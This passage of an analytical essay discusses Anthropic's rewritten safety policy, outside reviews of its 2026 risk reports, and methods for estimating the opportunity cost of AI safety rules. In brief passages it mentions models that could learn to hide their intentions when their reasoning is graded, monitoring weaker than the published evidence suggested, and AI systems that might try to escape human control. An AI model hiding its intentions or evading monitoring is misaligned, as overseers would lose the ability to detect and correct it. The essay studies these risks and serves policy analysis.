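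Another commenter objected that few people had mentioned money. Amodei stood to become a billionaire when Anthropic went public, and so did Karnofsky through his marriage to Daniela Amodei, the company's president. This is a good reason to discount Karnofsky's judgment that a pause by Anthropic would be bad for safety, because a pause could have cost his family a lot of money.

His admissions about weak security and biased risk assessment are more credible because they embarrass the company. But they also partly serve his interests, since each supports the case for loosening the policy.

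A different criticism starts from Anthropic's own reasoning. If it is impractical for one company to be careful alone, that company should work harder to get rules that bind everyone. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic was doing less than this reasoning required. One commenter argued that Anthropic could have used its ambiguous test results to raise the alarm instead of waiting for a consensus.

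In October, Nathan Calvin, an AI-safety advocate, listed the rewrite among nine reasons to doubt Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei replied that the company had played a key role in California's SB 53 and had argued for a stronger version than legislators passed. He defended the rewrite as necessary for flexibility.

### What the risk reports revealed

Karnofsky predicted that Anthropic would find it easier to write honest reports once an unfavorable conclusion no longer triggered a pause. Two risk reports and several outside reviews now provide some evidence about this prediction.

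Anthropic began writing such reports under the old policy. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the danger from misaligned models, and METR reviewed it. Anthropic therefore didn't have to drop its pause commitment to start publishing assessments or showing them to outside reviewers.

Anthropic published its first full risk report with the rewritten policy in February 2026. METR (2026) reviewed the report's section on AI systems that automate AI research and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models. METR thought the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk because of problems such as its sample size and how Anthropic had framed the questions.

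Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) was far more detailed, at 186 pages. It set out the argument about misaligned models in eight numbered claims and included a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model. The company raised its rating of that risk from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's commentary, discusses uncomfortable disclosures, including a case in which agents had access to sensitive resources without monitoring or restrictions. Anthropic had also exposed its models' written reasoning to grading during training, which could teach a model to hide its intentions. A company concerned only with looking safe would probably have left these disclosures out, so their inclusion counts in favor of Karnofsky's prediction.

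The outside reviews were less reassuring. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of the August argument about misalignment. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

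The reviewers based this review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. After seeing examples that the company had withheld from the public, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report could have become too confident, even though that report was long, detailed and in some places frank.

The automated-research section shows how a threshold can still influence what a company publishes. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2", the level at which its policy's threshold applied. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the actual speedup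 might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models available in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its early-warning threshold by then.

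The difference between 1.97 and 2.03 hardly matters for safety, and nobody can measure the figure that precisely. METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated an acceleration factor of about 2 by October on well-specified tasks, compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Brinsa notes that METR wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. Such an uncertain measurement gives a company a lot of room to choose whether to report a figure above or below a threshold.

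Five days after METR's review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. This fits Karnofsky's prediction that lighter consequences would make the company more candid, but Anthropic also had other reasons to be careful. METR had just challenged its earlier position, and a company about to sell shares can face legal trouble if it misleads investors.

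The admission also had milder consequences for Anthropic than it would have had under the old policy. According to Williams and Freund, passing the threshold for automated research now commits the company to pursue the relevant goals in its Roadmap. A comparable level of acceleration used to require safeguards that Karnofsky thought nobody could build in time. Milder consequences give a company less reason to deny crossing a threshold, but they also mean that admitting it may change very little.

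Outside review depends on what the reviewers are allowed to see and publish. For the October review, Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions. For the November assessment, it gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with researchers over about 11 weeks. It then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. That would be a real danger, but the redactions meant readers had to take much of METR's conclusion on trust.

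METR isn't a complete outsider either, since it helped develop the idea behind these policies. But it has criticized both risk reports, which suggests that this history hasn't made it too lenient. A larger problem is that researchers don't yet know how to do some of the necessary checks. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control.

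The reviews also took time from scarce specialists. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, co-wrote the October review, and Anthropic's researchers had to explain their data to METR for the November assessment. The reviews found weaknesses that readers of the public reports would have missed. Their effect on Anthropic's models is harder to see, because neither organization has identified a release that the reviews changed.

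### How far the case can be trusted

Karnofsky was well placed to see how the policy worked. He began advising Anthropic on it about a year after its adoption, and joined full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on it. He had also helped invent this kind of policy, so he was criticizing an idea he had once promoted. But he started pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, three months before Anthropic activated ASL-3. He had decided what was wrong before much of the evidence was available, which may have affected what he noticed and remembered.

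He recorded no hours, and nobody has published a list of the security projects that Anthropic postponed while it worked on weight protection. His account makes it plausible that the policy displaced useful safety work, but it doesn't show how much, and it can't show what would have happened without the policy. Other companies also built classifiers against biological weapons, so Anthropic might eventually have done so for commercial or legal reasons.

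Anthropic employed many people who already wanted to reduce risk, so a rigid requirement probably displaced more safety work there than it would elsewhere. At a developer that neglected both routine security and the protection of its model weights, the same requirement might have displaced a product launch and made the company safer.

Anthropic could rewrite its policy without a vote in any legislature, but the rewrite still took Karnofsky a year of what he calls a "very long and effortful process". The state laws apply to the framework a developer publishes under them, which for Anthropic is a separate document called the Frontier Compliance Framework. Keeping the two separate lets the company set ambitious goals in its policy without risking fines for missing them. It may also encourage the company to put as little as possible in the framework, which regulators can enforce.

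If a legislature had written ASL-4 into law in 2023, Anthropic couldn't have dropped the requirement when it proved out of reach. But the law would also have applied to its rivals, which would have greatly weakened Karnofsky's main objection to pausing, that less careful companies would take the lead.

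## How the opportunity cost could be estimated

Checking Karnofsky's suspicion about everyday security would require records of what Anthropic's engineers worked on and what they would have done instead. Government agencies often estimate how many hours complying with a rule will take, but they rarely try to find out how people would otherwise have spent those hours.

### Hours times wages

The usual method multiplies three figures:

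compliance cost = hours per firm × hourly wage × number of firms.

US agencies use this formula for the information they collect from the public, according to *Filling Out Those Federal Forms* (2018) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Future Society's estimate for European AI rules used a more detailed version of the same calculation.

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, proposed a reporting rule for frontier developers. A company planning a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or acquiring a very large computing cluster, would have had to notify the bureau every quarter. The company would then have had 30 days to answer questions about its security, safety tests and similar subjects. The bureau estimated in the Federal Register (2024) that reporting would take all companies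 combined 5,000 hours a year, and that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds.

Divided among 15 companies, 5,000 hours a year is about 333 hours each, or 1,000 if there are five companies. The notice gives no wage, but at the $100.61 an hour that California's economists assumed for lawyers, 333 hours would cost about $33,500.

*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reports that three industry groups told the bureau 5,000 hours was far too low. It also cites the head of a cryptocurrency payments company, who thought compliance could cost a company between $570,000 and $815,500 a year. Even the lower figure comes to about $1,700 for each of the 333 hours, so she must have expected much more work than the bureau did.

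California's estimate is more complete. The state's privacy agency was drafting a rule that would make businesses assess the risks of certain uses of personal information. Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, consulted people in industry and estimated 120 hours of extra work per firm in the first year. For the wage, they averaged the hourly pay of office staff ($25.91), compliance officers ($42.67) and lawyers ($100.61), which gave $56.40. The cost per firm was therefore

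120 × $56.40 = $6,768.

It was unclear how many of the 52,326 businesses under the state's privacy law would need an assessment, so the cost was estimated for a quarter, half and all of them. The first-year total ranged from $89 million to $354 million.

Each of these inputs is open to question. Behnke and colleagues gave the three wages equal weight because they had no way to estimate how much of the work each group would do. If lawyers did 60 percent of it, compliance officers 30 percent and office staff 10 percent, the average wage would be about $76 and the cost per firm about $9,100.

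The 120 hours also include only the work that the rule adds. A full risk assessment typically takes several employees months of work, but the economists reasoned that existing laws already required firms to gather most of the information. They assumed that every business was obeying those laws, and a firm that wasn't would have far more than 120 hours of work to do. Similarly, an estimate that assumes AI developers follow their own policies would be too low for those that don't fully do so.

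### Which way the errors run

Critics of California's figures mostly thought they were too low. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, argued in comments that the wages left out expenses that add 30 percent or more. Rinehart, of the American Enterprise Institute, pointed out that many small firms would have to hire consultants. At $148 an hour, a rate he found on a website that collects contract prices, 120 hours would cost $17,760.

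To get another estimate of the hours, he asked three language models in March 2025 to act as compliance officers and predict how long the work would take.

| First-year hours per firm | Official estimate | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed US reporting rule | 333 | 280 | 1,140 (Claude), 380 (Grok) |
| California risk assessments | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
| California rules on automated decisions | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |

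Rinehart concluded that governments were systematically underestimating the burden. His figures support this better for later years than for the first. All three models' estimates for California's risk assessments were at least 40 hours for each year after the first, compared with an official estimate of 18 to 36. But for the first year of the US rule, ChatGPT's estimate was below the official one and Grok's was only 14 percent above it.

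*The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (Rinehart, 2025) reports several models' estimates that complying with New York's RAISE Act would take 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year. The estimates date from June 2025, before New York amended the act. Even 2,810 hours would be only about 1.5 percent of the time of the fictional developer's 100 safety staff, and lawyers could do some of the work. For another California bill, the models' estimates of ten-year costs per company ranged from $620,000 to $8.3 million, a 13.4-fold difference. Part of that gap arises because the estimates cover both companies that only use an automated system and companies that develop one.

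A language model can list the tasks a statute creates, but it lacks information about what a particular company already does. Today's models are much more capable than those Rinehart used, but they would have the same limitation. A developer could test a model by having it estimate the hours for tasks for which the company has private timesheets. Without such a test, agreement between models is weak evidence, since they may have learned the same mistaken rules of thumb from the same texts.

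Official cost estimates can also change when a rule changes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025) reports that the California Privacy Protection Agency cut its ten-year estimate for the whole package of regulations from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion after narrowing their scope. The agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* puts the initial cost for a typical business at $6,058 to $65,312. In it, the agency estimates a cost for each practice but acknowledges that it lacks information about the relative benefits of the risk assessments and the cybersecurity audits.

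Nobody can check the 120-hour figure yet. According to *California Finalizes Pivotal CCPA Regulations on AI Cyber Audits and Risk Governance*, businesses have until the end of 2027 to assess activities that began before 2026, and the first filings are due on April 1, 2028. Those filings will contain a summary and a statement that the business did the assessments, so the agency would have to ask businesses how long the assessments took.

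GAO's *Paperwork Reduction Act* (2018) examined 200 requests by four federal agencies to collect information from the public. In 76 of them, the agency put no price on people's time. In 119, employees would be doing the work for their employer, and in 84 of those the agency left benefits such as insurance and paid leave out of the cost of their time, which understates it.

When agencies had no data on how long a task took, they used their own judgment. The Food and Drug Administration first assumed that a pharmacist needs five seconds to hand a patient a medication guide. After a distributor pointed out that some pharmacists would have to print the guide first, the agency raised its estimate to three minutes. GAO also found arithmetic mistakes. The estimate in one request was too low by as much as $270 million, and the estimate in another was too high by more than 12 million hours.

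The best evidence on whether cost forecasts tend to be too high or too low comes from comparing them with actual costs. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000) did this for 28 rules in *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*. Agencies had overestimated total cost for 14 of the rules and underestimated it for only 3. But the two main federal agencies they studied overestimated the cost per unit, such as the cost of removing a ton of pollution, about as often as they underestimated it.

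The estimated totals were too high largely because agencies misjudged how much the rules would achieve, partly because some firms didn't fully comply. If half the firms ignore a rule, it costs about half as much as expected but may also do only half as much good, so a lower cost than expected isn't always a good sign.

Firms also find cheaper ways to comply. In an earlier version of the paper, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) mention a forecast that a limit on the chemical hexachlorobenzene would force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle. The farmers took precautions and had to destroy only three. Anthropic's classifiers similarly became much cheaper to run.

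An official forecast of a rule's total cost is more likely to be too high than too low, but the estimates of hours and wages used to calculate it could be wrong in either direction. The evidence for this comes mainly from environmental and workplace-safety rules, where much of the spending was on equipment, so it may be a poor guide to procedures that depend on experts' time.

### From wages to shadow prices

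Even a perfect estimate of hours and wages would measure only compliance cost. Harrington and colleagues list the costs that official estimates normally leave out, including "shifted management focus" and "retarded innovation". Critics of AI safety rules worry about similar costs.

Wages are a sensible measure of lost staff time when a firm can hire freely. If a lawyer spends an hour on a new form, the firm can pay another lawyer for an hour, so its loss is roughly the wage. When no replacement is available, the firm loses the work. Wages also reflect what an employee is worth to the employer, so they leave out much of the value of safety research, which goes to the public and to other developers' customers.

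A shadow price corrects for this. Write *V*(*H*) for the largest reduction in risk that a safety team can achieve with *H* hours. The shadow price of an hour is

*V*(*H*) − *V*(*H* − 1),

which is the reduction in risk that the team would lose if it had one hour less. If a requirement takes *n* hours from safety work, and *n* is small compared with *H*, then

*d* ≈ *n* × shadow price.

Unlike the usual calculation, an opportunity cost estimate values hours by the work lost rather than by the wage, and counts only hours that would otherwise have gone to safety. Hours from a team with spare time have a shadow price of zero because using them displaces no other work.

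A shadow price in dollars can help identify which part of a requirement to cut. Suppose a rule requires 300 hours from lawyers at $100 an hour and 40 hours from an interpretability researcher at $150. The compliance cost is $36,000, and the lawyers' time accounts for five-sixths of it. But if lawyers are easy to hire and another hour of the researcher's time is worth $1,500 to the company, the opportunity cost is $90,000, and the researcher's time accounts for two-thirds of it. Saving 20 of her hours would then be worth more than saving 200 of the lawyers' hours.

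A company has to infer a shadow price because it can't look one up. If it has offered contractors $600 an hour for a skill and nobody has accepted, an extra hour of that skill is worth at least $600 to it. It can also ask research managers what they would do with another 100 hours, and how much computing power they would give up to get them. The price will vary over the year. An hour of an evaluator's time is probably worth much more in the week before a release than in the week after.

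These methods can mislead if the goal is safety. A company may offer $600 an hour because the person would make its product faster, but that price doesn't measure the work's effect on risk. To value the safety work, somebody has to judge how useful the postponed projects would have been. Outside researchers could rank a list of finished and postponed projects by usefulness, without being told which are which. Their ranking would still be an opinion, but it wouldn't come from people who want the rule to fail.

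Some of the loss may appear years later. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* suggests that opportunity costs could become much larger than compliance costs over time because growth compounds. Research can compound too, since a better test for deception invented this year would help developers test next year's models.

### Finding out what the hours displaced

Researchers have to find out what work was displaced before they can estimate its value. They have several ways to find out, but all of them work better with thousands of firms than with ten.

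Time sampling is the simplest. A program contacts safety staff at random moments and asks what they are working on. This avoids relying on memory, as the interviews at Johns Hopkins had to. With 100 staff, five prompts each per week and 50 weeks, a company would have 25,000 answers. If 5 percent of them were about a required procedure, the true share would probably be within about 0.3 percentage points of that. (The margin would be wider in practice, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other.)

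Sampling can measure how staff spend their time under a rule, but not how they would have spent it without the rule. To estimate that, the company needs to start sampling before the rule takes effect and compare the two periods, though other things will also have changed between them. A large sample from one developer also provides little evidence about the other nine. The companies that volunteer may be unusual, and staff who dislike a rule have a reason to exaggerate how much time it takes.

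A regulator can get a better comparison by staggering the start of a rule. Half the developers might begin in January and the rest a year later. If the early group's share of time spent on technical safety research falls from 70 to 66 percent while the late group's rises from 70 to 71, the estimated effect is a loss of five percentage points, because the late group shows roughly what would have happened without the rule.

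The small number of developers severely limits what a regulator can learn from this design. With ten developers, there are 252 ways to assign five to start early and five to start late by lot. If every early starter lost more research time than every late starter, the odds of that happening by chance would be 1 in 252. With four developers there are only six ways, so the odds of the same result would be 1 in 6. Developers in the late group may also start preparing early, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.

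Where a law applies only above some threshold, researchers can compare firms just above it with firms just below it. A well-known example is Section 404 of the American Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires managers and outside auditors to document, test and report on a company's internal financial controls (*The Debt-Equity Choice When Securities Regulations are Scaled by Equity Values*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016). Because much of the cost is fixed, the Securities and Exchange Commission repeatedly delayed the requirement for firms whose publicly traded shares were worth less than $75 million.

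Iliev (2010), in *The effect of SOX section 404*, used that delay to isolate the requirement's effects. Firms that had to comply reported their earnings more conservatively, which was part of the purpose. They also bore costs, and on balance compliance reduced the market value of small firms.

Market value is a useful measure because it reflects indirect costs as well as audit fees. If managers spend so much time on controls that they miss a good investment, the share price should fall. But market value measures only shareholders' gains and losses, so a fall in an AI developer's share price after a safety rule wouldn't show whether the rule had displaced safety research or a profitable product.

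Iliev had many firms near the $75 million threshold. The state AI laws set the threshold at $500 million in revenue, and there may be only one or two frontier developers between $400 million and $600 million. Widening the range would mean comparing a startup with a company a hundred times its size. Firms can also choose which side of a threshold to be on, such as by investing less or paying out cash. Researchers can reduce that problem by grouping firms by their size before anyone proposed the rule.

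The most direct method is trial removal, in which the company suspends a procedure for some randomly chosen releases and records what people do with the time. The construction researchers who banned the Take 5 cards did something similar, mainly to learn whether the cards worked. If suspending the fictional developer's procedure for one release frees 20 staff-months, and 8 of them go to safety research, then 40 percent of the time spent on the procedure would otherwise have gone to safety work.

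That percentage may be too low. Researchers are unlikely to start a year-long project in a four-month gap, so they may fill a short trial with small tasks. And if the procedure has been in place for years, the researchers who would have used the time best may have left. With only three releases a year, one unusual release could also determine the result. A trial might break the law unless the regulator grants a waiver. The company should keep testing with planted faults throughout the trial to detect whether safety gets worse.

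### A break-even calculation

A company that can't measure all this can still work out how effective a procedure must be to justify its opportunity cost. The fictional developer's safety staff work 1,200 staff-months a year and spend 60 of them, or 5 percent, on the procedure. The risk figures below are invented.

Assume that without its safety team the company would have a 2 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and that the team's work cuts this to 1 percent. If every hour were equally useful, losing 5 percent of them would add 0.05 percentage points of risk. But a manager would normally give up the least useful work first, so assume that a marginal hour is worth half the average. (Square-root returns, as in the earlier example with 100 hours, imply exactly this.) The loss is

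5% × ½ × 1 percentage point = 0.025 percentage points.

To break even, the procedure must remove at least that much risk, or 2.5 percent of the remaining 1 percent. If it has a one-in-five chance of working and otherwise does nothing, it must cut the risk by 12.5 percent when it works.

The result is very different if the procedure requires the team's best people. Suppose only the five deception specialists can carry it out and their hours are worth twice the average. The loss is then 0.1 percentage points. To offset this loss, the procedure must cut the remaining risk by 10 percent if it is certain to work, or by 50 percent if it has a one-in-five chance of working. A good monitoring system might plausibly cut risk by 12.5 percent, but it is hard to think of a single procedure that would halve it.

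(These percentages use the original 1 percent as the remaining risk. Dividing by the slightly higher risk after the staff have moved would turn 2.5 percent into 2.4 and 10 percent into 9.1.)

The table shows how much the procedure must cut the remaining risk when it works, assuming the company can now hire people to do some of the work and the procedure has a one-in-five chance of working.

| Who carries out the procedure | Safety staff time lost | If lost hours are worth half the average | If lost hours are worth twice the average |
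|---|---|---|---|
| Existing safety staff | 60 staff-months | 12.5% | 50% |
| New hires do two-thirds | 20 staff-months | 4.2% | 16.7% |
| New hires do all of it, after training by existing staff | 6 staff-months | 1.25% | 5% |

The procedure takes 60 staff-months in every row, but the cut it needs to achieve ranges from 1.25 to 50 percent. A regulator who knew only the staff time could not tell which figure applied.

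The last two rows assume that the company would not have hired these people without the rule. If it would have hired five more researchers with the same money, the rule has displaced their research instead. If that research is half as valuable as the average, losing it again adds about 0.025 percentage points of risk, and the procedure again needs a 12.5 percent cut.

The answer also depends on how much the safety team reduces risk. Suppose again that the procedure has a one-in-five chance of working, and that marginal hours are worth half the average. If the team's work cuts the annual risk only from 2 to 1.8 percent, the procedure needs to cut the remaining risk by 1.4 percent to break even. If the team cuts the risk from 2 to 0.5 percent, the procedure needs to cut the remainder by 37.5 percent. Requiring the same procedure could therefore be worthwhile at a company whose safety research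 achieves little, but a mistake at one whose research achieves a lot.

The displaced research might also have helped other developers. If it would have helped four similar companies as much as this one, the total loss is five times as large. The procedure would then need to cut this company's risk by 62.5 percent when it works, even if marginal hours are worth half the average.

Nobody knows the values of most of these inputs, least of all how much a safety team reduces the chance of catastrophe. The calculation is still useful because it shows which facts would change the decision. Finding out who does the work and whether the company can replace them would matter more than measuring exactly how long the procedure takes. Better evidence about whether the procedure works would also help. If a trial raised the estimated chance that it works from one in five to three in five, the cut in risk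 it would need to achieve, if it works, to justify its opportunity cost would fall from 12.5 to 4.2 percent.

### Records to keep

Most of the missing information is easy to record at the time and nearly impossible to reconstruct later.

| Record | Who keeps it | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked research plan and hiring budget from before the rule | Developer | What would staff have done otherwise? |
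| Hours on each requirement, by type of staff | Developer | Does the work use scarce specialists? |
| New hires for compliance, and where they worked before | Developer | Did another safety team lose them? |
| Postponed projects, with the reason and what became of them | Developer | What did the requirement displace? |
| Decisions that the procedure changed, and planted faults it caught | Developer | Does the procedure work? |
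| Original cost forecast, with every assumption | Regulator | Where was the forecast wrong? |
| Reports received, and which ones led to a question or action | Regulator | Does anyone use the reports? |

The research plan is the most important of these, and its date matters because a developer that writes it after the rule takes effect has an incentive to exaggerate the value of the displaced work. Filing the plan with the regulator or an auditor beforehand makes this harder. The developer could still pad the plan with projects it never meant to start, so someone should check how many of its planned projects it finished in earlier years.

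An AI regulator could collect the hours by surveying developers, as the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) surveys taxpayers every year about the time and money they actually spent. GAO singled out the IRS among the four agencies because of this survey. The IRS has to sample taxpayers, but an AI regulator could survey every large developer. The regulator would need to keep the answers confidential, since rivals could learn a great deal about a company's research from a list of its postponed projects. It could still publish the total hours next to its own forecast.

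The records shouldn't become another burden on the same specialists. If 100 safety staff each spent ten minutes a week filling in timesheets, that would take about 800 hours a year. Answering three random prompts a week, at 20 seconds each, would take about 80 hours.
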